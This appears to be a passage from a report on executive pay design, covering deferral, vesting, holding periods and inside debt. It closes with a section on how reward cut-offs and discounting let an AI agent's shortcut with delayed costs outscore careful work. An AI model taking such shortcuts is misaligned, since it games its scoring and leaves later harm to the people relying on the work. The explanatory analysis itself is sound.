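If shares become sellable on a fixed calendar date, an executive gains nothing by resigning early. Exxon Mobil's rule only partly removed the incentive to leave. Its executives had to hold half of each stock grant for ten years or until retirement, whichever came later. Someone who retired five years after a grant had to wait another five years to sell that half. But someone with a twelve-year-old grant could sell it the day she retired, so she still had a reason to retire early.

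Fixed dates work only if the executive can't hedge. If she buys derivatives that pay out when the stock falls, she may hold the shares for ten years without caring about their price. Bebchuk and Fried would therefore have the company keep a retired executive's shares in escrow and make her sign a statement that she hasn't hedged. They would also limit how much of her saleable stock she can sell in any year, and pay her the average price over a long period, so that she would gain little by timing a press release to raise the price.

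A chief executive whose stock pay is deferred past her departure might complain that it will depend on her successor's mistakes. Bebchuk and Fried answer that stock pay always depends on things she can't control, since industry and market factors explain about 70% of a typical share price's movements. That is true, but a longer wait still exposes her to more of this risk, and she will want extra pay for it.

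### What a longer wait buys

If a company grants an executive 10,000 shares every March, it will release 10,000 shares every March, however long it locks them up. A longer lock leaves her with more shares after she sells. With a three-year lock, she holds 30,000 shares just before each release and then sells a third of them. With a five-year lock, she holds 50,000 and sells a fifth.

The simplified version of Stein's model gives a rough idea of how much this helps. The table uses the same numbers as before, in millions of dollars, and assumes that she sells each batch on release.

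| Years locked | Fraction she is about to sell | Amount borrowed from the future | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Extending deferral from three years to five removes three-quarters of the loss. Extending it to ten removes most of the remaining quarter.

The calculation assumes that the damage reaches the share price before she sells her next batch. If investors take four years to notice a cancelled research project, an executive with a three-year lock will have sold all the shares she now owns by then, and the lock does nothing. With a five-year lock, only her newest batch would lose value. So the lock has to last at least as long as the damage can stay hidden.

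### The price of waiting

Executives generally value a delayed dollar less than the company does. They have bills to pay, and too much of their wealth is already in one place. Let *r*<sub>E</sub> be the executive's discount rate, *r*<sub>C</sub> the company's, and *V* the value of the pay to her today. Deferring it by *n* years costs the company

*V* × [(1 + *r*<sub>E</sub>)/(1 + *r*<sub>C</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

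If an executive discounts at 15% a year and her company discounts at 8%, the company must promise her $1.52 million in three years to give her something worth $1 million today. That promise costs the company $1.21 million in today's money. If it pays her in five years instead, it must promise $2.01 million, at a cost of $1.37 million. If it pays her in ten years, the cost is $1.87 million.

Deferral also makes shares worth less to her. If she needs an expected return of 15% to hold a stock that the market expects to return 8%, a share locked for five years is worth 73 cents to her per dollar of market value.

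*Do compensation plans with performance targets provide better incentives?* (Pinto and Widdicks, 2014) compares many kinds of option and stock plans that cost the company the same and were worth the same to the executive. It finds that making executives wait for a calendar date is efficient only up to three years, the usual vesting period at large US companies. But it measures how much incentive each plan provides over its whole life, not how well the plan protects against short-termism.

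The vesting study's figures allow a rough comparison of costs and benefits. An average of $785,000 of equity vested each quarter, or about $3.1 million a year. Stretching the wait from three years to five without leaving the executive worse off would raise the cost of that equity by 13%, or about $420,000 a year. By the study's estimate, $3.1 million of vesting equity is associated with about $600,000 less investment at the median company if each cut lasts one quarter, and $2.4 million less if each lasts a year. Even if the longer wait prevented every cut, the projects it saved would have to be worth between 17% and 70% more than they cost for shareholders to break even.

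Some projects are that good, but a company shouldn't count on it. The comparison leaves out bad mergers, and it would look better at big companies, where the chief executive's pay is smaller relative to assets. The 15% is only an illustration. With an executive who discounts at 10%, the two extra years would add less than 4%.

Locked stock can also make an executive too cautious. If she can't sell any of it, a risky project threatens a large part of her wealth, so she may turn it down even when shareholders, who own many stocks, would want it. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier models in which this caution is a reason to let some equity vest early.

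### Waiting for evidence

How long to defer pay also depends on how quickly the results of a decision become clear. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, weigh the information a company gains by waiting against the agent's impatience. Economists use "agent" to mean anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as an executive or a loan officer.

One of their examples is a loan officer whose carelessness shows up only when borrowers default. With numbers added for illustration, the first default in her portfolio might arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year if she is careful and 0.4 a year if she is careless. Being careful takes effort that she values at $100,000. The bank can't see the effort, so it promises her a bonus after *t* years if nothing has defaulted by then.

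Carelessness reduces her chance of getting the bonus by the fraction

*I*(*t*) = 1 − e<sup>−0.3*t*</sup>.

The bonus must therefore be worth at least $100,000/*I*(*t*) to her today, or she won't be careful. A longer wait makes *I* larger, so the bonus can be smaller. But each year of delay also makes a bonus of a given value to her more expensive for the bank, again assuming that she discounts at 15% and the bank at 8%.

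| Years until payment | How much carelessness cuts her chance of the bonus | What the bonus must be worth to her today | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | $386,000 | $411,000 |
| 3 | 59% | $169,000 | $203,000 |
| 5 | 78% | $129,000 | $176,000 |
| 6 | 83% | $120,000 | $175,000 |
| 10 | 95% | $105,000 | $197,000 |

The bank does best by waiting just under six years. At that point the information is growing at the same percentage rate as the cost of delay. In the notation of Hoffmann and colleagues,

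*I*′(*t*)/*I*(*t*) = Δ*r*,

where Δ*r* is the gap between the two discount rates, about 6.3% a year with continuous compounding. A year either way makes little difference, but paying after one year would be a very expensive mistake.

The answer changes if she has a good outside offer. If the bank has to offer her a package worth $200,000 to hire her, it can't save money by shrinking the bonus below that. It only needs to wait until it has enough information to keep her careful, which takes 2.3 years. Waiting that long costs the bank about $231,000, compared with $292,000 for six years. This is one reason executives in demand might have shorter pay horizons without their boards having done anything wrong.

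Gopalan and colleagues found that pay horizons are longer at companies that do more research. The theory also fits this finding if these companies learn little at first and much more later. If the agent dislikes risk, the best contract spreads payments over more dates and, as time passes, requires better performance for the same payment. Private equity managers' pay often works this way.

Locked shares are a crude version of this contract. In the model, information can only improve with time because the company looks at the whole history and can ignore anything irrelevant. By contrast, a share held for ten years pays the final price, which includes the effects of the next chief executive and the next recession.

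### Staying exposed after retirement

Unlike the loan officer, who acts only once, a chief executive makes decisions every year, and each year's pay affects the others. Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues model an executive who chooses how hard to work, how much to save privately, and whether to raise this year's stock return at the expense of a later year's.

They propose putting her expected pay into an account that holds cash and enough company stock to make effort worthwhile. In their example, giving up a week's holiday would raise the company's value by 10%, and the holiday is worth 6% of her pay to her. With $10 million in the account, $6 million in stock is just enough. If the share price then halves, she has $3 million in stock and $4 million in cash. The holiday is now worth $420,000 to her, while working would gain her only $300,000. The account therefore uses $1.2 million of its cash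 to buy more stock, which restores her incentive without giving her extra pay for a falling share price. A longer vesting period alone would not restore her incentive.

The executive can withdraw only part of the account each year, and if she can manipulate returns, some of it stays locked after she retires. Another example from the paper shows why. An executive works for three years and lives on her pay for five. She can add 0.6 percentage points to this year's return by taking a full point off next year's. Under the basic contract, each point of return in year 3 raises her pay by about a third of a percent in years 3, 4 and 5. Manipulating the return just before she retires would therefore give her 0.2% more in each of those three years, and somebody else would bear the loss.

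The solution is to link her pay in years 4 and 5 to the year-4 return as well, at 0.3% per point. She now loses 0.3% in each of two years, which exactly offsets her gain from the trick. If the damage could stay hidden for five years, her pay would have to stay linked to the stock for five years after she left. Stanley O'Neal's exit agreement with Merrill Lynch worked somewhat like this, since his unvested stock continued to vest on its original schedule.

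Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues argue that an older executive should be able to withdraw a larger fraction of her deferred pay each year because she has fewer years left to spend it, so longer deferral isn't always better. They also prefer gradual vesting to recovering pay after the fact, because gradual vesting doesn't require the board to make a later decision.

### Why the last years are different

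The contract in *Dynamic CEO Compensation* removes short-termism completely. The paper argues that this is worth the cost because the damage from short-termism grows with the size of the company, while the cost of preventing it depends only on the chief executive's pay. For the median company in the vesting study, the rough calculation above puts the damage and the cost much closer together.

Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, find that the best contract allows some manipulation. Pay that depends on performance in 2030, for example, encourages effort that year and deters earlier manipulation, since the damage might show up by then. But it also encourages manipulation in 2030. A company that wanted no manipulation at all would have to settle for less effort.

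While a chief executive still works at the company, linking her pay to the stock in later years is good value because it both deters manipulation and motivates her work in those years. After she retires, the link only deters earlier manipulation, but the company must still compensate her for the risk. It therefore links less of her pay to the stock after retirement than it would need to stop manipulation entirely. As retirement approaches, her long-term incentives weaken and she manipulates more.

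So a rise in short-termism before retirement doesn't prove that the board wrote a bad contract. Marinovic and Varas cite a 1991 study in which Dechow and Sloan argued that chief executives tend to cut research spending at the end of their tenure. The vesting study's evidence about older executives is weak but consistent with this pattern.

The two models also differ on whether good performance should bring vesting forward. In Marinovic and Varas's contract, vesting speeds up after good results and slows down after bad ones, which lets the company adjust the executive's long-term incentives without disturbing the short-term ones. Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues worry that an executive could inflate the stock price to trigger early vesting and then cash out. In their model, good returns let her swap some stock for cash, but the cash stays locked in case the returns later reverse.

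### The fear of losing unvested pay

Longer vesting can cause the short-termism it is meant to prevent. Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, models a new chief executive whose talent nobody knows yet, including her. She divides a budget between a quick project and a more profitable slow one. If the early results are poor, the board replaces her and she forfeits her unvested options.

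Suppose she has $4 million in unvested stock, which is 1% of the company. Moving money to the quick project would reduce the company's long-run value by $10 million but make her 10 percentage points less likely to be fired. She would lose $100,000 on her stock and gain an expected $400,000 from the lower risk of forfeiting it, so she moves the money. If the stock had already vested but she couldn't sell it, moving the money would only lose her $100,000.

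Laux's remedy is close to Bebchuk and Fried's. Some of the options should vest early, but the executive shouldn't be able to exercise them until the long-run results are known. Cash severance would make her less afraid of dismissal, but it wouldn't give her a stake in the long-term project.

Laux doesn't recommend letting everything vest early, because the fear of dismissal also makes a chief executive work harder. Some quick projects are useful, because their early results help the board find out whether it hired the right person. A university might likewise encourage a new assistant professor to publish some minor papers before attempting a major one. The problem is likely to be worst for recent outside hires. Long vesting works in the usual way for an established chief executive whom the board isn't considering replacing.

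Unvested pay also keeps executives from leaving. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) measures this effect using the accounting change that led companies to remove vesting periods. In a draft of the paper, the rate of voluntary chief executive departures rose from 6% to 19% at companies that did so. Even if the true effect is half as large, a board that adopts early vesting and long holding periods will lose a strong way to keep its executives.

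Whether that is a loss depends on who leaves. If a rival wants the chief executive because she is good, the prospect of forfeiting her shares helps the company keep her, although the rival can often compensate her for them. If she is staying only because her shares vest in eighteen months, the company may be better off without her. A mix, such as three years of vesting followed by two years of holding, looks like a reasonable compromise.

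### Does longer-term pay improve companies?

The studies of vesting dates show what happens when executives can sell soon, but it doesn't strictly follow that a longer wait would help. Simply comparing companies that choose long-term pay with those that don't is weak evidence of what the pay itself does, because the companies that choose it may already have patient boards.

Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, avoid this problem by comparing companies where shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to longer-term results narrowly passed or narrowly failed. A company where such a proposal gets 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it gets 49%, but the first is much more likely to adopt it. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The companies where the proposals narrowly passed went on to have higher value and better operating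 performance, and they invested more in innovation and in relations with employees and other stakeholders.

This is the best evidence that longer-term pay helps shareholders, and it bears on a question the investment studies left open. However, the proposals covered several kinds of long-term pay, so the results don't show whether deferring pay for five years is better than deferring it for three. They also come from companies where about half of the voting shareholders already wanted a change. Companies whose shareholders are content with the pay plan may have less to gain.

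### What companies and regulators do now

Most pay plans are still far shorter than ten years. FCLTGlobal's *The Risk of Rewards* puts the average duration of chief executives' pay at 1.7 years at companies in a large global stock index.

Britain has gone further than the United States. Edmans and colleagues note that the 2018 revision of the UK Corporate Governance Code raised the minimum combined vesting and holding period for executives' shares from three years to five. Companies can depart from this minimum if they explain why. Many meet it with three years of vesting followed by two of holding, so their executives risk losing the shares during the first three years and can't sell them until five years have passed.

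In a 2017 position paper, Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, called for companies to provide a substantial part of chief executives' annual pay in shares locked for at least five and preferably ten years, even if the executive resigns or retires. This proposal is nearly the same as Bebchuk and Fried's fixed-date plan. According to Benedict and King's *Can Extended Equity Vesting Periods Break the Dominance of Performance-Based Compensation?*, the bank also argues that performance conditions are complex and expensive and can lead to higher pay overall.

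In the United States, much of the change concerns how investors judge pay. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a large proxy adviser, extended the period over which it compares a chief executive's pay with the company's performance from three years to five, for shareholder meetings from February 2026 (Bisman and Broaddus, *ISS and Glass Lewis 2026 Policy Updates*). Separately, ISS will now look more favourably on shares that vest with time alone if executives have to wait long enough for them, unless the shares are a special one-off award.

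Few companies grant time-based awards that take five years or more to vest. Benedict and King, who work for ISS's corporate advisory arm, counted only 27 such companies in the Russell 3000 in 2025, down from 46 in 2020. Only two of the 27 granted no performance-based awards. Investors seem more open to the idea than its low uptake suggests. In a 2025 ISS survey, 31% of US investors favored three years of vesting followed by at least two of holding, making it the most popular structure. Another 21% wanted performance conditions regardless of the vesting period.

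The 27 companies had a median shareholder return of 16.2% over five years, compared with 10.7% at companies that used performance-based awards and 7.5% at those that didn't. This is weak evidence that long deferral improves returns, because a few lucky companies can move the median of such a small group, and a board whose stock has done well may find it easier to persuade executives to wait a long time for their pay.

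British regulators are moving in the other direction. After the financial crisis, they made senior bankers wait up to eight years to receive their bonuses in full. In October 2025, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority cut this to four years and allowed the first payments after one year instead of three, aiming to make Britain more attractive to banks without encouraging reckless risk-taking.

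The theory doesn't settle whether this was a mistake. In the loan officer example, paying after four years costs the bank only about 5% more than paying after six. But that bank bears all of the loan losses, while in a real crisis taxpayers may bear some of them, so banks left to themselves would probably choose too short a wait. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) examines a problem with compulsory deferral. In its model, a banker has to win new business, which the bank sees immediately, and check its quality, which becomes clear only later. A rule that delays all bonuses makes it more expensive to reward both tasks. The bank then redesigns the whole contract, and the banker may check less carefully than before.

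### Too much patience

A chief executive can also care too much about the distant future, or be too confident in predicting it. In *Long-Term Bias* (2020), the legal scholars Michal Barzuza and Eric Talley argue that managers are often overoptimistic about their own long-term projects, and that this can cause losses as bad as those from short-termism. They think impatient activist investors can help by pushing back against managers who keep spending on a failing plan.

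Longer deferral doesn't correct overoptimism. An executive who wrongly believes that a $100 million project will be worth $150 million in ten years will be happy to hold her stock for ten years. If she had to sell after three, the market's doubts about the project would lower the price she received. That helps only if the market's estimate is better than hers, and it may not be.

Executives can focus too much on the long term without being overoptimistic, as managers paid entirely in stock do in Narayanan's later model. In *Agency Conflicts over the Short and Long Run*, by Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec, an executive works separately on current earnings and on growth. Even under the best contract, she may put too much effort into either one.

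A board will also find excessive long-termism hard to detect. A chief executive who is wasting money on a ten-year plan and one who is building something valuable can both report poor profits in year three. If the board has agreed to wait until year ten to judge them, it may keep the wasteful one for seven more years.

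## Do pensions and deferred debt make executives guard against long-run losses?

A chief executive who must hold her shares for ten years has good reason to care what they will be worth in year ten. But shares can't be worth less than nothing, so if the company fails owing more than it owns, its lenders bear the rest of the loss, however long she had to hold her stock. Some economists therefore want companies to pay executives partly in debt, so that they lose money when lenders do. Many executives already hold such debt, called inside debt, in the form of pensions and deferred pay that the company may not pay in full if it fails.

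### A gamble with the lenders' money

Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $100 million. If it plays safe, it can repay its lenders but has nothing left for its shareholders. The chief executive could instead bet everything on a venture that is equally likely to leave the company with $160 million or $20 million. The average outcome is $90 million, so the expected loss is $10 million.

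Shareholders would still like her to try it. They get $60 million if it works and are no worse off if it fails, an average gain of $30 million. The lenders get their $100 million if it works and only $20 million if it fails, an average loss of $40 million. If she owns 2% of the shares, she expects to make $600,000 and accepts. If she also owns 2% of the debt, she refuses, because she expects to lose $800,000 on the debt.

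If a company ends up with assets *A* and owes *D*, shareholders receive max(*A* − *D*, 0) and lenders receive min(*A*, *D*). These always add up to *A*, so someone who owns the same fraction of both cares only about the company's total assets.

The temptation is strongest when the company is close to failing. The table compares three companies that each owe $100 million and take on the same venture, which either adds $60 million or loses $80 million. Changes are averages, in millions of dollars.

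| Assets beforehand | Shareholders | Lenders | Executive with 2% of shares | Executive with 2% of shares and debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +30 | −40 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 140 | +10 | −20 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 180 | −10 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Shares alone are enough to make the executive refuse at the healthiest company, but at the other two, locking up her shares for longer wouldn't change her answer.

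### From a colleague's question to a theory

Jensen and Meckling (1976) raised the idea near the end of their paper on how ownership affects managers. A colleague, David Henderson, had asked why debt held by the manager played no part in their analysis. They admitted that they hadn't found a satisfactory way to include it. But they pointed out that a manager who held the same fraction of the debt as of the shares would have no reason to shift losses onto lenders. Researchers now measure how close an executive is to this position with the ratio

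*k* = (her inside debt / her equity) / (company's debt / company's equity).

When *k* is 1, she gains nothing by moving value between shareholders and lenders. When it is below 1, she can gain from gambles like the one above, and when it is above 1, she may be more cautious than shareholders would like.

Jensen and Meckling also wondered why large companies didn't seem to use such arrangements. They thought one possible reason was that a manager's wages already work somewhat like debt, since she may lose her job if the company goes bankrupt.

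*Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) shows formally why giving executives debt works better than the simpler remedy of a bonus for keeping the company solvent. The bonus depends only on whether the company fails, while the value of debt also depends on how much lenders recover if it does.

Suppose a company owes $100 million and will fail unless a risky gamble succeeds. If the chief executive closes it now, lenders recover $80 million. If she gambles, there is a 20% chance that the company will be worth $110 million and an 80% chance that lenders will recover only $10 million. A $1 million bonus for staying solvent is worth nothing to her if she closes the company and $200,000 on average if she gambles, so the bonus encourages the gamble. If she instead owns 2% of the debt, closing the company is worth $1.6 million to her and gambling only $560,000 on average.

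Shareholders set executive pay, and Edmans argues that they gain from protecting lenders by paying the chief executive partly in debt, because the company can then borrow more cheaply. Lenders can anticipate the gamble. In the first example, they would value a promise of $100 million at only $60 million if they expected her to take the bet.

Holding equal fractions of the company's debt and equity is ideal only if an executive's whole job is choosing projects. She also has to work hard, and her effort usually matters most when the company does well, which is when it raises the value of her shares but not her debt. Edmans and Liu therefore find that she should usually hold a larger fraction of the shares than of the debt. She should hold a larger fraction of the debt if her effort, such as selling off side businesses, mainly raises the company's liquidation value.

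A mix of equity and debt also shifts toward debt automatically as a company's value falls, as Edmans explained to Knowledge at Wharton. Suppose an executive owns 2% of the equity and 2% of the debt of a company with $300 million of assets and $100 million of debt. She has about $4 million in shares and $2 million in debt. If the assets fall to $110 million, her shares are worth about $200,000, and nearly all her remaining stake is in debt.

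In *The false promise of risk-reducing incentive pay*, the legal scholar Kelli Alces argues instead that inside debt is an inefficient way to adjust incentives as a company changes. Pensions do seem less flexible than the mix in the model. If a company pays off its loans, the pension it owes its chief executive doesn't shrink, so her *k* rises even though nobody decided to make her more cautious.

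### What companies owe their executives

Sundaram and Yermack (2007), in *Pay Me Later*, collected pension data for 237 large companies and found that the yearly growth in pensions made up about 10% of chief executives' pay, and about 13% for those aged 61 to 65. As executives got older, the balance of their incentives shifted from equity toward debt. Economists had long assumed that executives held little debt in their own companies, largely because companies disclosed so little about it.

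Better data came in early 2007, when new SEC rules made companies report the value of pensions and deferred pay. Wei and Yermack (2010), in *Deferred Compensation, Risk, and Company Value*, report that more than two-thirds of the chief executives in a standard pay database had some inside debt, and seven had over $100 million of it.

A traditional pension usually grows by a company-wide formula based on years of service and average cash pay. Deferred pay is salary or bonus that an executive leaves with the company, usually until retirement. To preserve a tax advantage, companies almost never set aside protected money for either, so executives normally rank with other unsecured creditors if the company fails.

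However, some deferred pay does not work like debt. Many companies let executives invest it in company stock, which exposes them to the same one-sided bet as ordinary shares. Others offer a choice of mutual funds. The amount the company owes then rises and falls with the funds, although the executive can still lose it if the company fails.

### How investors and lenders reacted

Wei and Yermack used the new disclosures to study how investors reacted. Their sample was 244 companies whose chief executives had inside debt. The companies had 1,010 publicly traded bonds in total, and Wei and Yermack measured price changes over the two days from each filing. For 29% of the chief executives, *k* was above 1.

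Among those executives, a higher *k* went with a rise in the company's bond price, a fall in its share price and lower volatility in both. Below 1, differences in *k* had no clear effect. This fits the theory closely, since investors seem to have expected executives with a lot of inside debt to take fewer risks. The shares lost more than the bonds gained, so investors apparently thought some of this caution would be wasteful. The published version, *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (2011), reports the same movements in prices and volatility.

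The shares might also have fallen because investors learned that the company owed its chief executive more than they had thought. But that wouldn't explain why its bonds rose, because a larger pension competes with the bondholders' claims.

The share-price result is less secure. A simple comparison of companies above and below a *k* of 1 shows a significant gain for bondholders in the first group but no significant loss for shareholders. The loss appears only in regressions that account for how far above 1 each executive's *k* was. A more recent study, described in LexBlog's *How Corporate Insiders Perceive CEO Inside Debt* (2024), found that company insiders buy more of the stock when the chief executive has more inside debt relative to equity. Insiders may think that outside investors undervalue cautious companies, or they may prefer safer shares.

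Lenders have also taken inside debt into account when pricing loans. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Contract* (Anantharaman, Fang and Gong, 2011) examined private loans made from 2006 to 2008. Companies whose chief executives had a higher *k* borrowed more cheaply and accepted fewer covenants, which restrict what a borrower may do.

The published version, *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* (2014), distinguishes executives' unsecured supplemental pensions from ordinary staff pensions, which have more protection if the company fails, and from deferred pay that executives can withdraw early. Lenders charged less when the executive couldn't collect until after the company's other debts were due. This makes sense, because an executive who can take her money out in year three has little reason to worry about a loan due in year five. The researchers conclude that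 inside debt reduces the conflict with lenders only when it pays out like debt.

### What cautious executives do differently

Sundaram and Yermack found that chief executives with strong debt incentives managed their companies in ways that made default less likely. In *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and the Riskiness of Firm Investment*, Cassell, Huang and colleagues found that companies whose chief executives had more inside debt borrowed less, spent less on research, operated in more lines of business, and held more assets that they could sell easily. Their share prices were also less volatile.

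Inside debt may not cure short-termism, since it goes with lower research spending even though it may not pay out for decades. In theory, this is because a pension exposes executives to the risks of research without a share in the gains. If a drug succeeds, the company's shares may triple in value, but the pension stays the same. If the drug fails and bankrupts the company, the pension may be worth very little. A chief executive can therefore plan decades ahead and still turn down the research.

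Suppose a company has $120 million of assets and owes $100 million. A research programme would leave it with either $180 million or $80 million, with equal chance, so it creates $10 million of value on average. Shareholders gain $20 million on average and lenders lose $10 million. A chief executive with 2% of the shares and 2% of the debt gains $200,000 and goes ahead. But if she has 1% of the shares and 4% of the debt, she gains $200,000 on the shares, loses $400,000 on the debt, and turns the programme down.

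Jensen and Meckling had foreseen this problem and suggested that a company could correct it by giving the manager stock options, which pay off only when the company does very well. That would restore her appetite for risk, but options that vest soon would also tempt her again to raise the share price before she sells.

### Banks in the financial crisis

Banks are a natural place to look for the benefits of inside debt because they run almost entirely on borrowed money, and the crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed which of them had taken large risks. In *Inside Debt and Bank Risk*, Van Bekkum (2016) measured how much inside debt the chief executives and chief financial officers of 319 American banks held at the end of 2006, then followed the banks' shares from July 2007 to March 2009. Earlier papers, including one by Bennett, Güntay and Unal, had examined inside debt and bank risk, but Van Bekkum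 tried to account more fully for banks that disappeared during the crisis and for the fact that banks don't set pay at random.

The average bank's shares lost 53% of their value. A one-standard-deviation increase in the log of the chief executive's *k* was associated with a loss 8.0 percentage points smaller. Banks with more inside debt were also less likely to lose 80% or more. About 17% of the banks were taken over or delisted during the period, and van Bekkum included their final share prices so that failed banks would count.

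Banks whose chief executives had more inside debt also seem to have made different decisions. By the end of 2008, they had taken smaller write-downs on bad loans and investments, by roughly 0.8% of total assets for each standard deviation of *k*, compared with average write-downs of 3.3%. They had also expanded one kind of short-term borrowing less in the first seven months of 2007. Data on this borrowing covered only about 100 banks, but the result is useful because most of the borrowing took place before the crisis began.

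Dividends also move money out of lenders' reach. According to *CEO inside debt and convertible bonds*, Srivastav, Armitage and Hagendorff found in 2014 that bank chief executives with more inside debt were more likely to cut payments to shareholders.

This evidence doesn't prove that shareholders did better in the long run, because banks with little inside debt lost more in the crisis but had also gained more before it. Inside debt may simply have made both the gains and the losses smaller. That would still help depositors and taxpayers, who mostly don't share in the gains.

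### Does inside debt cause the caution?

Companies that offer generous pensions may be cautious for other reasons. Wei and Yermack note that inside debt is most common at large companies in slow-growing industries, such as utilities and manufacturing. Executives also choose how much of their pay to defer, and someone who expects trouble is unlikely to leave her bonus with the company. In both cases, safer companies would have more inside debt even if it didn't make them safer.

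Van Bekkum tested whether the result comes from executives pulling their money out of weak banks by looking only at whether chief executives had a pension, since they have less control over that than over deferred pay. Banks whose chief executives had pensions lost 9.5 percentage points less than the other banks. This makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out that safer banks are more likely to offer pensions.

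To isolate the effect of inside debt, researchers look for something that changes how much of it an executive holds but doesn't otherwise affect risk. Anantharaman and colleagues used state income tax rates, because an executive in a high-tax state gains more from deferring her pay, and a bank has little reason to consider her personal tax bill when it prices a loan to her company. Their results held up under this test. The method could still mislead if high-tax states have different kinds of companies, but the findings are probably the best evidence that inside debt itself matters to lenders.

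Van Bekkum used age, because pensions grow as executives get older. This left the estimated effect of chief executives' inside debt on share losses about the same size but much less precise. The effects on volatility and three measures of extreme losses were not significant, and two of the four changed sign. The results for chief financial officers were somewhat stronger. Age is also a questionable choice, because older executives may behave differently for reasons unrelated to their pensions. In the vesting study by Edmans and colleagues, for example, older executives appeared to cut investment more when their shares vested.

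Researchers also disagree about why inside debt exists. Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson argued in 2005 that chief executives used weak disclosure rules to give themselves large pensions that shareholders wouldn't notice. Edmans and Liu show that inside debt can be efficient, but boards may not have chosen it for that reason. A company-wide formula based on years of service looks more like habit than design. If boards didn't choose pensions to control risk, it is harder to dismiss the link between pensions and caution as something they planned.

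### Waiting longer and losing more

A company can give executives a longer pay horizon or exposure to severe losses without giving them both. Shares locked for ten years give a chief executive a long horizon, but no financial reason to care whether lenders recover 80 cents on the dollar or 10 if the company defaults. After its government bailout, the insurer AIG tied executives' bonuses to units whose value depended 80% on the price of its junior debt and 20% on its stock. Even a unit that paid out after one year would expose executives to the risk of a much later failure, because bond prices fall as soon as investors think default has become more likely.

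Most pensions both delay pay and expose it to loss, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes executives' behaviour. The lower research spending suggests that exposure to loss matters a lot, since a longer horizon alone should make research more attractive. The finding about early withdrawal suggests that timing also matters, at least to lenders.

Inside debt is therefore a better remedy for reckless gambles than for neglected investment. Even its effect on gambles is limited, because a pension can't fall below zero either, so an executive can lose only what the company owes her. It wouldn't deter someone with nothing to lose, which may include an AI agent. In van Bekkum's sample, the median bank chief executive had $940,000 of inside debt and $6 million in shares. The typical *k* was about a third, well below the level at which a chief executive would be indifferent to shifting losses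 onto lenders.

Inside debt also gives executives a reason to guard only against losses that reach the company's creditors. If investors expect the government to rescue a bank's bondholders, the bonds' price will hold steady even as the bank takes bigger risks, and a bonus tied to that price will do little to discourage those risks.

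## What happens when an AI agent is scored before its actions have taken effect?

Pensions and holding periods keep a chief executive exposed to results that arrive years after her decisions. The developer of an AI agent controls more directly how far ahead results count, by choosing when the training program stops adding up rewards and how much it discounts later ones. Either choice can make an action with harmful later effects score well.

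### Cut-offs and discounts

Researchers call the total reward from a run the return. With discounting, it is

*r*<sub>1</sub> + *g* *r*<sub>2</sub> + *g*² *r*<sub>3</sub> + …,

where *g*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by *g* once more. If scoring stops after *T* steps, the last term is *g*<sup>*T*−1</sup> *r*<sub>T</sub>.

As a rule of thumb, an agent that discounts rewards by a factor of *g* per step looks ahead about 1/(1 − *g*) steps, though the weight on later rewards shrinks gradually instead of stopping at a cut-off. The estimate comes from adding up a reward of 1 at every step forever, which gives a discounted total of 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*). When *g* is 0.99, the total is 100, the same as 100 steps at full weight and nothing afterwards. A reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its undiscounted value,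 and one 500 steps away for less than 1%.

These horizons are measured in steps. The bug-fixing agent from the start of this report took 60 steps in about forty minutes, so at that pace a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of a little over an hour. A two-year horizon would require a factor of about 0.9999994. For an agent like this, the developer's choice between 0.99 and 0.999 hardly matters, because the cut-off at submission excludes later effects either way.

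### A shortcut with a two-year bill

Suppose an agent can finish a job in two ways. A shortcut gains 10 points now, then loses 1 point a month for 24 months. Careful work gains 7 points now and loses none later. If all months count equally, the shortcut scores −14. The table shows the shortcut's score when the developer stops counting earlier or discounts later losses by a fixed rate for each month of delay. Careful work scores 7 in every case.

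| Scoring stops after | No discount | *g* = 0.9 a month | *g* = 0.7 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day of the job | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Month 2 | 8 | 8.29 | 8.81 |
| Month 3 | 7 | 7.56 | 8.47 |
| Month 12 | −2 | 3.54 | 7.70 |
| Month 24 (all costs counted) | −14 | 1.72 | 7.67 |

Without a discount, the shortcut wins if scoring stops before month three, ties at month three and loses after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses once the window reaches four months. At 0.7 it wins however long the developer waits, so a longer window doesn't help if the discount is too steep. With no cut-off, the shortcut's score is

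10 − *g*(1 − *g*<sup>24</sup>)/(1 − *g*),

which equals 7 when *g* is about 0.75. By the rule of thumb, that is a look-ahead of four months.

Training would strengthen a winning shortcut even if the agent knew nothing about the monthly costs.

### When the task ends and when only the recording stops

A run can end because the agent can get no more reward, as when a walking robot falls over and can't get up, or because the developer's time limit expires while the robot is still walking. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that confusing the two cases causes an agent to learn incorrectly.

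Many training methods have the agent learn a value estimate, *v*, which predicts the reward still to come from any situation. After a step that earns *r* and leads to a new situation *s*, the method adjusts the estimate for the previous situation towards

*r* + *g* *v*(*s*).

If the task has really ended, the second term should be zero. A common mistake was to set it to zero at time limits as well, which amounts to assuming that a robot in mid-stride has no future. The repair is to keep the value estimate when only the recording has stopped. The return for a run of *T* steps then becomes

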